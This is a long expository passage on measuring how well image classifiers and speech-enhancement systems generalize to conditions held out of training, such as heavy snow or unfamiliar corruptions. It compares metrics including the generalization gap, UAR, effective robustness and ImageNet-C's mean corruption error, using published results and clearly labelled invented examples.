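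The earlier *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reached a different result about matched accuracy. It fine-tuned three networks on photos with noise or blur up to the maximum strength, keeping half of each batch clean to preserve accuracy on clean photos. People still did better on both noise and blur. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement, because Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, some of them on a single kind of alteration. If so, training on the same kind of severe data can leave a network better or worse than people, depending on when the data is introduced and what proportion of the training it makes up.

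The same data can also help one network and harm another. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) made nine training sets of 500 small CIFAR-10 photos each. One set was clean, and the others had noise, rotation or both. They tested each classifier on 69 sets, many with stronger noise or larger rotations than the training photos.

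Training on altered pictures raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, in every case. It lowered the average, minimum and maximum accuracy of ResNet50, a deeper network. But ResNet50's accuracy also varied less from one test set to another, so it would have seemed more robust under a measure based only on steadiness, even though it had become less accurate.

Dai and Berleant claim that training on pictures with two alterations improves both the accuracy and the robustness of classifiers, but their ResNet50 results do not support the accuracy claim. They also replaced the clean training pictures with altered ones instead of adding to them, so the more varied training sets contained no clean pictures. Each set had only 500 pictures, so the results may be weak evidence about classifiers trained on thousands.

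### Withheld values inside and outside the range

The blur results suggest that a classifier needs training examples from the top of a severity range more than from the middle. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested this on pictures in which the researchers know and control every property. Their most realistic dataset, MPI3D, has about a million photos of objects attached to a robotic finger. The photos vary in seven ways, including the object's colour, the camera's height and the finger's position.

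The networks had to report the value of each property from the picture. The team divided the data in several ways, three of which matter here:

- **Random.** The training pictures come from the full range of every property.
- **Interpolation.** Training leaves out values inside the range, such as the middle one of three camera heights.
- **Extrapolation.** Training leaves out the highest values, such as the top camera height and the last four of 40 finger positions.

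Training used about 30% of the pictures each time, so a difference between the results cannot come from the amount of data. The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the property)

A score of 100% means every answer is perfect. A score of 0% is no better than always giving the property's average, and a negative score is worse. The table gives results for MPI3D and for Shapes3D, a dataset of simple computer-drawn rooms. "CNN" is a plain convolutional network.

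| Network and dataset | Random | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Shapes3D | 100.0% | 97.3% | 48.9% |
| CNN, MPI3D | 99.8% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet, MPI3D | 100.0% | 54.6% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MPI3D | 100.0% | 29.4% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, MPI3D | 99.8% | 43.6% | 54.1% |

The random division estimates matched performance, because a network that scores 99.8% across the whole range cannot be making large errors on the many pictures that contain high values. Withholding the highest values therefore lowered the plain network's score on MPI3D by about 81 points.

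Withholding values inside the range lowered the same network's score by about 73 points on MPI3D but by less than 3 on Shapes3D, so interpolation is evidently not always easy. The spacing of the values may matter, because when a property has only three values, the middle one is far from both neighbours. The face experiments also left a wide gap, training at 15 and 75 degrees and testing in between, so their interpolation errors may be well above what matched training would give.

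The pretrained ResNet-50 did better outside the range than inside it, but this exception did not hold on a computer-drawn version of the same scenes. There, the same pretrained network scored 48.7% on interpolation and 11.2% on extrapolation, with a large spread between runs. Schott and colleagues also varied the plain network's depth, length of training and regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), and added noise, blur and random erasing to the training pictures. None of these usual remedies significantly improved extrapolation.

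When a value was outside the training range, the networks tended to predict one closer to the training average. For example, a network trained only on small and medium objects would tend to classify a large one as medium. But when only one property was outside its range, the networks still predicted the other properties nearly as well as after random training, though less consistently.

This second result matters more for traffic signs, because a sign classifier has to report the sign, which corresponds to one of the other properties, rather than how heavy the snow is. The 81-point loss comes mostly from asking networks to name the withheld values, so it greatly overstates how much accuracy a sign classifier would lose if its training data had no blizzards. The figure is more relevant to a system that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a car ahead. The second result could understate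 the loss for signs, however, because heavy snow can cover a sign, while a new finger position usually leaves an object's colour visible.

### How widely the hard conditions have to be spread

A training set can include the hard conditions for every object or only for a few. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, studied this difference with more than 7 million computer-generated pictures of everyday objects, from 54 classes with 50 objects each. Every object has a standard appearance, and the team could change its pose, size, position or background, or the colour of the light.

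The team first fine-tuned 11 pretrained models on standard pictures, without any variation, and tested them on new objects. Average accuracy was 82.7% when the new objects had their standard appearance. It fell by 50 points when the pose changed, 22 when the background changed and 20 when the size changed, but by only 6 when the position changed and 3 when the light colour changed.

They then put variation into the training set in three ways.

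The team raised the share of varied pictures for every object from 5% to 95%. The drops in accuracy became smaller for every kind of change, but those for pose and size were still large when half of the pictures varied. Training with only a few hard pictures would therefore have given a low matched accuracy for pose and made the shortfall look smaller than it was.

When 5% of the objects varied and the rest kept their standard appearance, the drops for position and light colour grew to nearly 40 points, from about 5 and 2 points with no variation. The drops shrank again as more objects varied, and for some kinds of change they reached their smallest size once half of the objects varied.

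The team varied half of the objects in half of the classes. The average accuracy gap for the other classes was then 50 points, more than twice the average drop without any variation. Of these classes, only those very similar to a varied one did better.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the harm from varying a few objects as overfitting, meaning that the models learned details of those objects that did not apply to others. A misleading cue probably adds to the problem when only some classes vary. If chairs appear upside down in training and lamps never do, a model can treat "upside down" as evidence for a chair and then misclassify an upside-down lamp.

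The same error could occur with traffic signs. Suppose a carmaker has blizzard pictures of stop signs but none of yield signs. A classifier trained on them could learn that heavy snow means "stop" and misread snowy yield signs more often than a classifier that had never seen a blizzard. The shortfall would then be negative, and the carmaker might wrongly conclude that blizzard pictures are useless. To estimate how much severe pictures can help, the comparison classifier needs severe pictures of many different signs of every type.

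### Unlabelled pictures and larger training sets

A car driving through a blizzard collects unlabeled pictures of it, which adaptation methods can use to adjust a trained classifier to the new conditions. Schneider and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that corruption benchmarks, which test a classifier without letting it adapt, understate how robust it could be in use.

Accuracy after adaptation differs from both held-back and matched accuracy because the classifier learns from the severe pictures without their labels. Suppose a classifier reads 60% of signs correctly in level 5 snow, 70% after adapting to unlabelled level 5 pictures, and 81% after training on labelled ones. Unlabelled pictures recover 10 points of the 21-point shortfall, and the other 11 require labels. A team could use this split to decide whether to pay people to label its blizzard pictures.

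Such a gain is not guaranteed, as the impossibility theorem of Ben-David and colleagues and ADDA's mixed results on house numbers both show.

Adaptation also takes time and examples. A car that drives into sudden heavy snow has to read the first sign before it has collected any examples to adapt to, so the held-back score is the relevant one for that sign. After an hour of driving in the same snow, the adapted score may be a better guide.

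Adding more data from other conditions is another way to narrow the shortfall. Evidence comes from speech segregation, in which software separates a voice from background noise. *The benefit of combining a deep neural network architecture* describes a system trained on only 210 utterances and tested with different stretches of the same noise, a babble of six talkers. The system made speech only modestly easier to understand, which the paper attributes partly to the small training set. It cites earlier systems with much larger training sets that improved intelligibility even in acoustic conditions missing from their training.

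More data of this kind would raise accuracy on the test condition while still keeping that condition out of training. However, the cited systems do not isolate the effect of quantity. At least one had a larger training set but probably also an easier task, because it used 20-talker babble, which fluctuates less than six-talker babble and sounds less like a single voice.

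## Scores that compare the result with a reference model

A score of 60% in heavy snow is hard to interpret without knowing what score was possible. Some researchers therefore keep the severe condition out of training and compare the result with a reference. The reference can be a second model trained on the test condition, the published accuracy of such models, or the trend across many existing models.

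### A second model trained on the test condition

Speech enhancement software removes noise and echo from a recording of someone talking. A system trained on one collection of recordings usually does worse on another, but the new collection may simply be harder to clean up. To separate these causes, Gonzalez, Alstrøm and May (2023), in *Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems*, trained a reference model for each test. It has the same design as the model under evaluation but learns from the test condition. They define the generalization gap as

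G = 100 × (1/F) × Σ (Eᵢ − E_ref,i) / E_ref,i

Here Eᵢ is the evaluated model's score in the i-th of F repetitions, and E_ref,i is the reference model's score on the same test. If the score is accuracy, E is A(k, s) and E_ref is M(s), so the gap is the negative of the shortfall, as a percentage of matched accuracy.

The team used five collections each of speech, background noise and room echoes. It trained each network on either one or four collections of each kind, then tested it on the collections left out. Every network trained on 30 hours of simulated recordings, so using more collections increased the variety of the training data but not the amount. No spoken sentence appeared in both training and testing.

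The table shows the results when speech, noise and room were all unfamiliar. The scores are average improvements in signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, and the gaps are the team's own figures. The first network is simple, with two hidden layers, and the others are more recent designs.

| Training collections of each kind | Network | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Reference model | Gap |
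|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Simple network | 6.30 | 3.78 | 5.47 | −31% |
| One | Conv-TasNet | 9.24 | 3.09 | 8.50 | −64% |
| One | DCCRN | 7.84 | 3.50 | 7.24 | −52% |
| One | MANNER | 7.60 | 3.29 | 7.06 | −54% |
| Four | Simple network | 5.47 | 5.19 | 6.30 | −17% |
| Four | Conv-TasNet | 8.50 | 6.24 | 9.24 | −32% |
| Four | DCCRN | 7.24 | 6.09 | 7.84 | −22% |
| Four | MANNER | 7.06 | 6.18 | 7.60 | −19% |

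After training on one collection of each kind, Conv-TasNet scored 6.15 decibels lower in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. The reference model scored 8.50 decibels, so only 0.74 decibels of the drop came from harder test recordings, and the other 5.41 came from missing training data. Dividing 5.41 by 8.50 gives the gap of 64%.

With this training, Conv-TasNet was the best of the four networks in familiar conditions and the worst in unfamiliar ones. After training on four collections of each kind, it was the best in both, though only narrowly in unfamiliar conditions. Unfamiliar speech reduced performance the most. When only the speech was new, Conv-TasNet's gap on a measure of intelligibility was 68% after training on one collection. Unfamiliar noise had much less effect. After training on four noise collections, the three recent networks had signal-to-noise gaps of 5% or less.

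The rows for four collections show a weakness of the method. The simple network lost only 0.28 decibels in unfamiliar conditions but was 1.11 decibels below its reference model. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a difficulty of −0.83 decibels, as if the unfamiliar recordings were easier. But the reference model had trained on a single collection of each kind and could specialise in it, while the evaluated network had to handle four. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that with only five collections the gap cannot close, because it approaches the difference between a specialised model and a general one.

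They considered training the reference model on both the original and the test collections, but rejected this because the two models' training sets would become more alike as the original set grew more varied, and that alone would shrink the gap towards zero. This objection is weaker for a severity test with a low cut-off. For example, a training set with snow levels 0 and 1 is very different from one with levels 0 to 5.

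The method requires a lot of training. The team trained 40 networks of each design, or 160 in total. Speech, noise and room could each come from one collection or from the other four, which makes eight combinations, and the team repeated each combination five times. Many of these networks served as the evaluated model in one test and the reference in another. A severity test for one condition could use far fewer networks, because a single extra classifier trained on all the levels provides a reference for each level.

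### Using the gap for classifiers

The formula works for a classifier with accuracy in place of decibels. In Vasiljevic and colleagues' blur experiment, held-back accuracy was 66.9% and matched accuracy was 87.9%, so the gap is (66.9 − 87.9)/87.9, or −24%.

An improvement of zero decibels means that the software achieved nothing, but a classifier that guesses among 14 equally common signs still gets about 7% right. If held-back accuracy is 60% and matched accuracy is 81%, the gap relative to matched accuracy is −26%, or −28% after subtracting the guessing rate from both scores. This correction matters more when there are few classes or when both scores are low.

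A small percentage gap in accuracy can also hide a large difference in errors. A classifier that scores 97% against a reference of 99% has a gap of only −2%, but it misreads three times as many signs as the reference. Reporting both accuracies next to the gap avoids this problem.

Gonzalez and colleagues rotated their collections because some were much easier than others. Even in familiar conditions, Conv-TasNet's improvement in perceived speech quality ranged from 0.57 to 1.32 across the five single-collection tests. They warn that someone could pick the most favourable test and claim strong generalization. These repetitions are harder to copy with severity levels, which cannot rotate because the withheld levels are always the highest. A team could instead average the gap over several conditions, such as snow, rain and haze, although the average would depend on the conditions chosen.

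The formula also assumes that the reference model scores higher. It usually does, but in experiments by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, training on generated heavy rain made classifiers worse at reading signs in heavy rain. Compared with a reference trained on that rain, the classifier trained on milder rain would have had a positive gap because the reference was poor, not because the classifier generalized perfectly.

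### Dividing by a published reference accuracy

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to score classifiers on attacks missing from their training. An attack searches for a change to a picture that makes the classifier answer wrongly. The snow attack, for example, adds artificial snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction to mislead the classifier as much as possible. Every attack has a size limit, ε, which works like a severity level.

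The reference is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). This is the best accuracy against attack A at size ε that the team achieved by training classifiers on pictures altered by attack A. The score for a classifier M uses six sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

UAR stands for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness. The example below uses the published reference accuracies for the snow attack on 100 ImageNet classes and invented accuracies for the classifier.

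| | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy (ATA) | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 409.1 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 80 | 70 | 58 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 262 |

The score is 100 × 262/409.1, or 64. A score near 100 implies that the classifier performs about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack, according to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work for a general audience. The formula on the team's code page, *advex-uar*, omits the factor of 100, so the same classifier would score 0.64 there.

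The formula divides one sum by another instead of averaging six separate ratios, which gives more weight to sizes at which the reference is accurate. In the example, the average ratio would be only 58%, because the classifier does worst at the largest sizes and those would count as much as the small ones. Dividing the sums also keeps very low reference accuracies from distorting the score. The reference accuracy is 1.1% against the largest version of an attack based on JPEG compression. A classifier that reached 2.2% by luck would have a ratio of 200% at that size, but the extra 1.1 points would raise UAR by only 0.3.

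The same calculation works for snow levels above a cut-off. Dividing the sum of A(k, s) over the withheld levels by the sum of M(s) over the same levels gives the share of matched accuracy that the classifier keeps without the severe data. In the invented four-level example near the start, the sums are 318 and 358, so the score is 89%. This score hides a 21-point shortfall at level 5 because the classifier does nearly as well as its reference at level 2.

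For each attack, Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes to bring the reference accuracies close to those for a standard pixel attack, whereas the CURE-TSR team set its levels by eye. The match is only approximate, since at the largest size the reference still classifies 64.7% of foggy pictures correctly but only 1.1% of those altered by the JPEG attack. OpenAI reports that too narrow a range of sizes can reverse conclusions about robustness.

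Building the table takes most of the work. Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks. Others can use their reference accuracies and need only six evaluations per attack, with no training.

This saving depends on everyone accepting the same reference. The published accuracies for ImageNet come from one design, ResNet-50, and the team recommends using them for other designs as well. A larger network could therefore score higher because of its size alone, and the formula allows scores above 100. The training data may also differ. The team applied its score to networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the reference networks had trained on 100. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 classes classified 94.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 86.7% for one with ordinary training on the 100 classes. UAR does not show how much of a classifier's score comes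 from such an advantage.

For the reference, the team took the best result at each size from classifiers trained at a range of sizes, so the six numbers may come from different classifiers. This is why even networks trained on the tested attack score below 100. The highest score against each attack was above 80 and often above 90.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced UAR with UA2, a plain average of accuracy over eight attacks. The main text does not explain the change. One practical advantage is that researchers can add an attack without training a new set of reference classifiers, and the revised collection has 19 attacks. But UA2 does not show what accuracy was achievable. The best classifier in the main comparison scored about 28%, and readers cannot tell whether training on the attacks would have raised that to 35% or 70%.

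### The trend across many existing models

Since accuracy on ordinary and difficult pictures tends to rise together, someone who develops a special training method and reports higher accuracy in snow may just have built a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to credit a model only for accuracy beyond what its ordinary performance predicts. They call this effective robustness:

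ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the changed conditions, and β gives the accuracy the trend predicts. To find β, the team measured both accuracies for 78 standard ImageNet models, converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), then plotted the results and fitted a line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

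Suppose that, on the fitted line, a change in conditions halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which halve to 2 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 66.7%. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which halve to 4.5 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 81.8%. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. With this invented line, the first has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and the second −5.8, although the second classifies slightly more pictures correctly under the changed conditions.

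The study covered 204 models and 213 test conditions, though the paper's sizes for its three groups of models add up to only 194. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that other researchers collected by ImageNet's procedure, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Most special training methods gave little or no effective robustness on unmodified photos like these. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best such model cut the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. More images alone were not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

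Effective robustness to artificial corruptions, including simulated snow and fog, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues reserve "natural distribution shift" for unmodified photos, so CURE-TSR's snow would count as synthetic. A high score on those snow images does not necessarily mean that a classifier copes better with ordinary changes between photo collections.

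Measuring effective robustness requires no new training if enough suitable models already exist. They do for ImageNet, but for the 14 sign types of CURE-TSR, a team would first have to train dozens of classifiers to obtain a trend. All of them would need the same cut-off, because a model that had already seen blizzards in training would score above the trend line for that reason. The cut-off is hard to check for models trained on large photo collections. Some of the models with positive effective robustness were trained on a billion Instagram photos, which may well include conditions missing from the smaller ImageNet training set.

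A model can also rise above the line by becoming less accurate. In one test on video frames, models trained to resist small pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 models among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method causes, and ask for both to be positive.

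The models used to fit the line did not train on the test condition either, so the line does not provide matched accuracy and cannot separate difficulty from shortfall. Taori and colleagues address difficulty by choosing unmodified test photos with human-reviewed labels, on which an ideal classifier should lose little accuracy, but the same assumption cannot be applied to pictures in which snow hides the sign.

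### Criticism of the line

Even with unmodified photos, reviewed labels may be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined test sets built from pictures that existing models misclassify. These sets collect labelling errors, because a model that is right also appears to fail when the label is wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

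Such errors could distort effective robustness if they lower some models' scores more than others'. Guo looked at ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that the image-text model CLIP misclassified in each of 324 zoomed crops. For 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers was correct. Some of these pictures were probably included because CLIP named the right object and was marked wrong, so correcting the labels might help models similar to CLIP most. However, the effect on accuracy and rankings was modest when Guo scored models on the ImageNet pictures against the classes that people had found in each one. The best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

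ImageNet-A, another collection of misclassified photos, had an estimated error rate of about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's, so the problem does not affect every difficult test set. A straight line fits ImageNet-A badly for a different reason. Its makers selected photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these photos, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They had to fit separate lines for the two groups. A single line would have credited or penalised models according to how they compared with ResNet-50.

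Guo's criticism applies less to tests like CURE-TSR, which add weather to labelled signs instead of selecting signs that classifiers misread. But an unreadable picture at level 5 affects the score much as a wrong label does, because a classifier can get it right only by luck.

### When two methods tie

Suppose methods P and Q each train a classifier on mild weather, and the two classifiers have the same accuracy in heavy snow and in heavy haze, which were held back from training. Each method also trains a second classifier on both mild and heavy weather. All the figures are invented.

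| Condition | Method | Held-back accuracy | Matched accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | P | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Heavy snow | Q | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Heavy haze | P | 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| Heavy haze | Q | 60% | 64% | 4 points |

The held-back test gives no reason to prefer either method, but Q would be better by 14 points with pictures of heavy snow, and P would be better by 18 points with pictures of heavy haze.

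Only a reference that uses the same method as the classifier under test shows this. The gap of Gonzalez and colleagues would be −3% for P and −19% for Q in snow, and −27% for P and −6% for Q in haze. UAR divides by a shared reference, so P and Q remain tied. If the published reference accuracy in snow were 80%, both methods would score 87.5. A shared reference helps in comparing snow with haze, but it cannot change the order of two methods on the same test.

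Effective robustness breaks the tie in favor of the method with lower accuracy on clean pictures, because the trend line rises with clean accuracy. If P reads 97% of clean signs and Q reads 93%, Q scores higher in both snow and haze, even though its shortfall in snow is larger than P's.

A small shortfall does not necessarily mean that a model extrapolates well. P loses only 2 points in snow because it learns little from snowy pictures. After training on one collection of each kind, the simple speech network had the smallest signal-to-noise gap of the four designs, but its reference models also had the lowest scores. The network did perform best in unfamiliar conditions, but the gap alone could not have shown this.

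### Who trains the reference, and on what

A team that trains its own reference model has an incentive to train it badly. Suppose a classifier scores 70% in withheld snow and a well-tuned reference would score 85%. If the team stops after one attempt at the reference and gets 76%, it can report a shortfall of 6 points instead of 15. The reference should get as much tuning as the classifier under test, and the team should publish the reference's accuracy so that others can check whether they can beat it.

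If a benchmark's organisers publish a table of reference accuracies, they remove this temptation and nobody else has to train the reference models. But the table goes out of date. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues published reflect the training methods and network of 2019, so a high score today may partly reflect general progress since then. Updating the table would fix that, but old and new scores would not be comparable unless the organisers recalculated the old ones.

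The amount of training data affects the result. Gonzalez and colleagues gave every model 30 hours, so the gaps they measured do not include the benefit of a larger training set. This is the right design for measuring the value of including severe conditions. But a carmaker deciding whether to film a blizzard wants to know what the new footage would add to the data it already has, so its reference model should train on both.

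The choice between a specialist and a generalist reference can also matter. In the speech experiments, references trained on one collection of each kind scored higher than those trained on four, by 0.83 decibels (13% of the specialist's score) for the simple network and 0.54 decibels (7%) for MANNER. The simple network has only 1.5 million adjustable numbers to MANNER's 21 million, and probably had less room to learn several conditions at once. Robey's four-layer sign classifier is also small, so a specialist reference might overstate how much a classifier for all weathers would gain from training on blizzard pictures.

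## Holding back whole kinds of variation instead of levels

The best-known alternative to a severity cut-off keeps every level of a condition out of training, even the mild ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this design with ImageNet-C. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photos at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four of digital damage, such as JPEG compression.

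### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "networks should not be trained on these images", but in their detailed protocol, training on the test corruptions is only "discouraged", and anyone who does it should report it. Teams may train on ImageNet and any other dataset, and may add distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich keep the test corruptions out of training because, they argue, fitting them directly would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. A classifier trained on artificial snow would recognise objects in snowy pictures better, so its snow score would be accurate, but researchers would overestimate how well it handles corruptions outside the test. The 15 kinds in the test represent all the others a camera might produce, and they can do so only if they are equally new to the classifier.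 Hendrycks and Dietterich compare this with people, who easily recognise things through an Instagram filter they have never seen.

The design also lets teams tune settings without using any of the test conditions. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for this, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

### Mean corruption error

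Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, the corruption error of classifier f is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

Here E(s, c) is the share of photos that f gets wrong at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on clean photos, so it compares how much accuracy the networks lose when photos are corrupted. The error rates below are invented, except for AlexNet's 43.5% error on clean photos, which is real.

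| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 24% | 35% | 45% | 58% | 72% | 85% | 295 |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 52% | 61% | 72% | 84% | 91% | 360 |

The corruption error is 295/360, or 82%. The relative corruption error is (295 − 5 × 24)/(360 − 5 × 43.5), or 123%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes at every level, but its accuracy falls by more percentage points overall from where it started.

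Real networks followed this pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement since AlexNet came from better overall accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. However, some designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photos (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

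Like the UAR score of Kang and colleagues, mCE divides one sum by another, but its reference network, AlexNet, had trained only on clean photos. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how hard fog is for a network that hasn't trained on it, but doesn't show how well a network that has could do. A high mCE could therefore mean that the corruptions are hard even for networks trained on them, or that the tested network does worse than it could.

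### A stronger version or a new condition

ImageNet-C in effect sets the cut-off to k = 0 for all 15 kinds at once, so every accuracy on it is an A(0, s). Robey's classifiers were trained on light snow, but a classifier tested on ImageNet-C has been trained on no artificial snow at all, so even level 1 is new to it.

A method can suit one of these tests and be useless for the other. Robey's generator has to learn from pictures of snow, so it can prepare a classifier for heavier snow but not for a condition that nobody anticipated. AugMix mixes general-purpose image edits, so it needs no examples of the test condition. The severity test is more useful to a carmaker that knows its cars will meet snow, while a test that holds back whole kinds of variation is more useful to a company whose users upload photos from any camera, through any filter.

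The conditions in ImageNet-C are new to the classifier but not to researchers, who have known the list of 15 since the benchmark appeared. They can choose edits to the training images with that list in mind without breaking the rule against training on the conditions themselves.

### Training edits that resemble the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed how training can prepare a classifier for a corruption that it officially excludes. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photos with different families of edits and tested them on motion blur, which was in none of the families. Classifiers trained with geometric edits, such as shifting the picture sideways, did much better than one trained on clean photos, but those trained with colour edits did not. The training procedure overlays several edited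 copies of a photo, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained network, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. They described an edit t by the average change it makes to the features:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

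The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here A is a sample of 100,000 edits from the training scheme, and the average is over 100 random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if at least one sampled edit is close to the corruption.

They used the closest edit instead of the average one because a classifier needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, even though the distance between averages grew steadily as the share fell.

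The team then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine common edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so classifiers trained with edits that resembled a corruption tended to do better on it. The measure failed for brightness, possibly because brightness varies so much between ordinary photos.

If resemblance explains high scores on ImageNet-C, scores should fall on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the originals, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their error rates, show how many points each method gains over ordinary training.

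| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
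| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix scored more than 4 points better on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training photos, and noise makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which uses a broader range of edits, kept more than half.

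The new corruptions are probably not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from edits to the training images. Three of them made fewer errors on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates at most 1.1 points higher.

The rankings still depend on the choice of corruptions. One new corruption, blue sample noise, is similar in concept to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and the team suspects that its measure failed in this case. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% from ordinary training. AugMix's error was still about 3 points lower, so some robustness carries over to unfamiliar corruptions.

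The four tuning corruptions have the same weakness as the training edits. Mintun and colleagues point out that these corruptions resemble the test ones (Gaussian blur in the tuning set is similar to defocus blur in the test set), so a team that tunes on them learns something about the test. They propose treating corruptions like any other data and splitting them into tuning and test sets that do not resemble each other.

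### Photos from the web

Mintun and colleagues knew which edits their classifiers had trained on, but nobody has looked through the training sets of networks trained on hundreds of millions of web photos. One such set is LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. They conclude that most of these corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web data. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean either that a model copes well with unfamiliar pictures or that it saw many pictures with the same corruptions, such as blur, during training.

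However, having some blurred photos in training does not guarantee a good score. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives failure scores on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. At severity 5, a CLIP network trained on LAION-400M scored 64.2, barely better than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, which scored 65.4. A larger CLIP network trained on about 2 billion web pictures scored 29.6. The networks differ in design and size as well as data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of the data. But they suggest that including a few bad photos among millions is not equivalent to deliberately training on the test corruptions.

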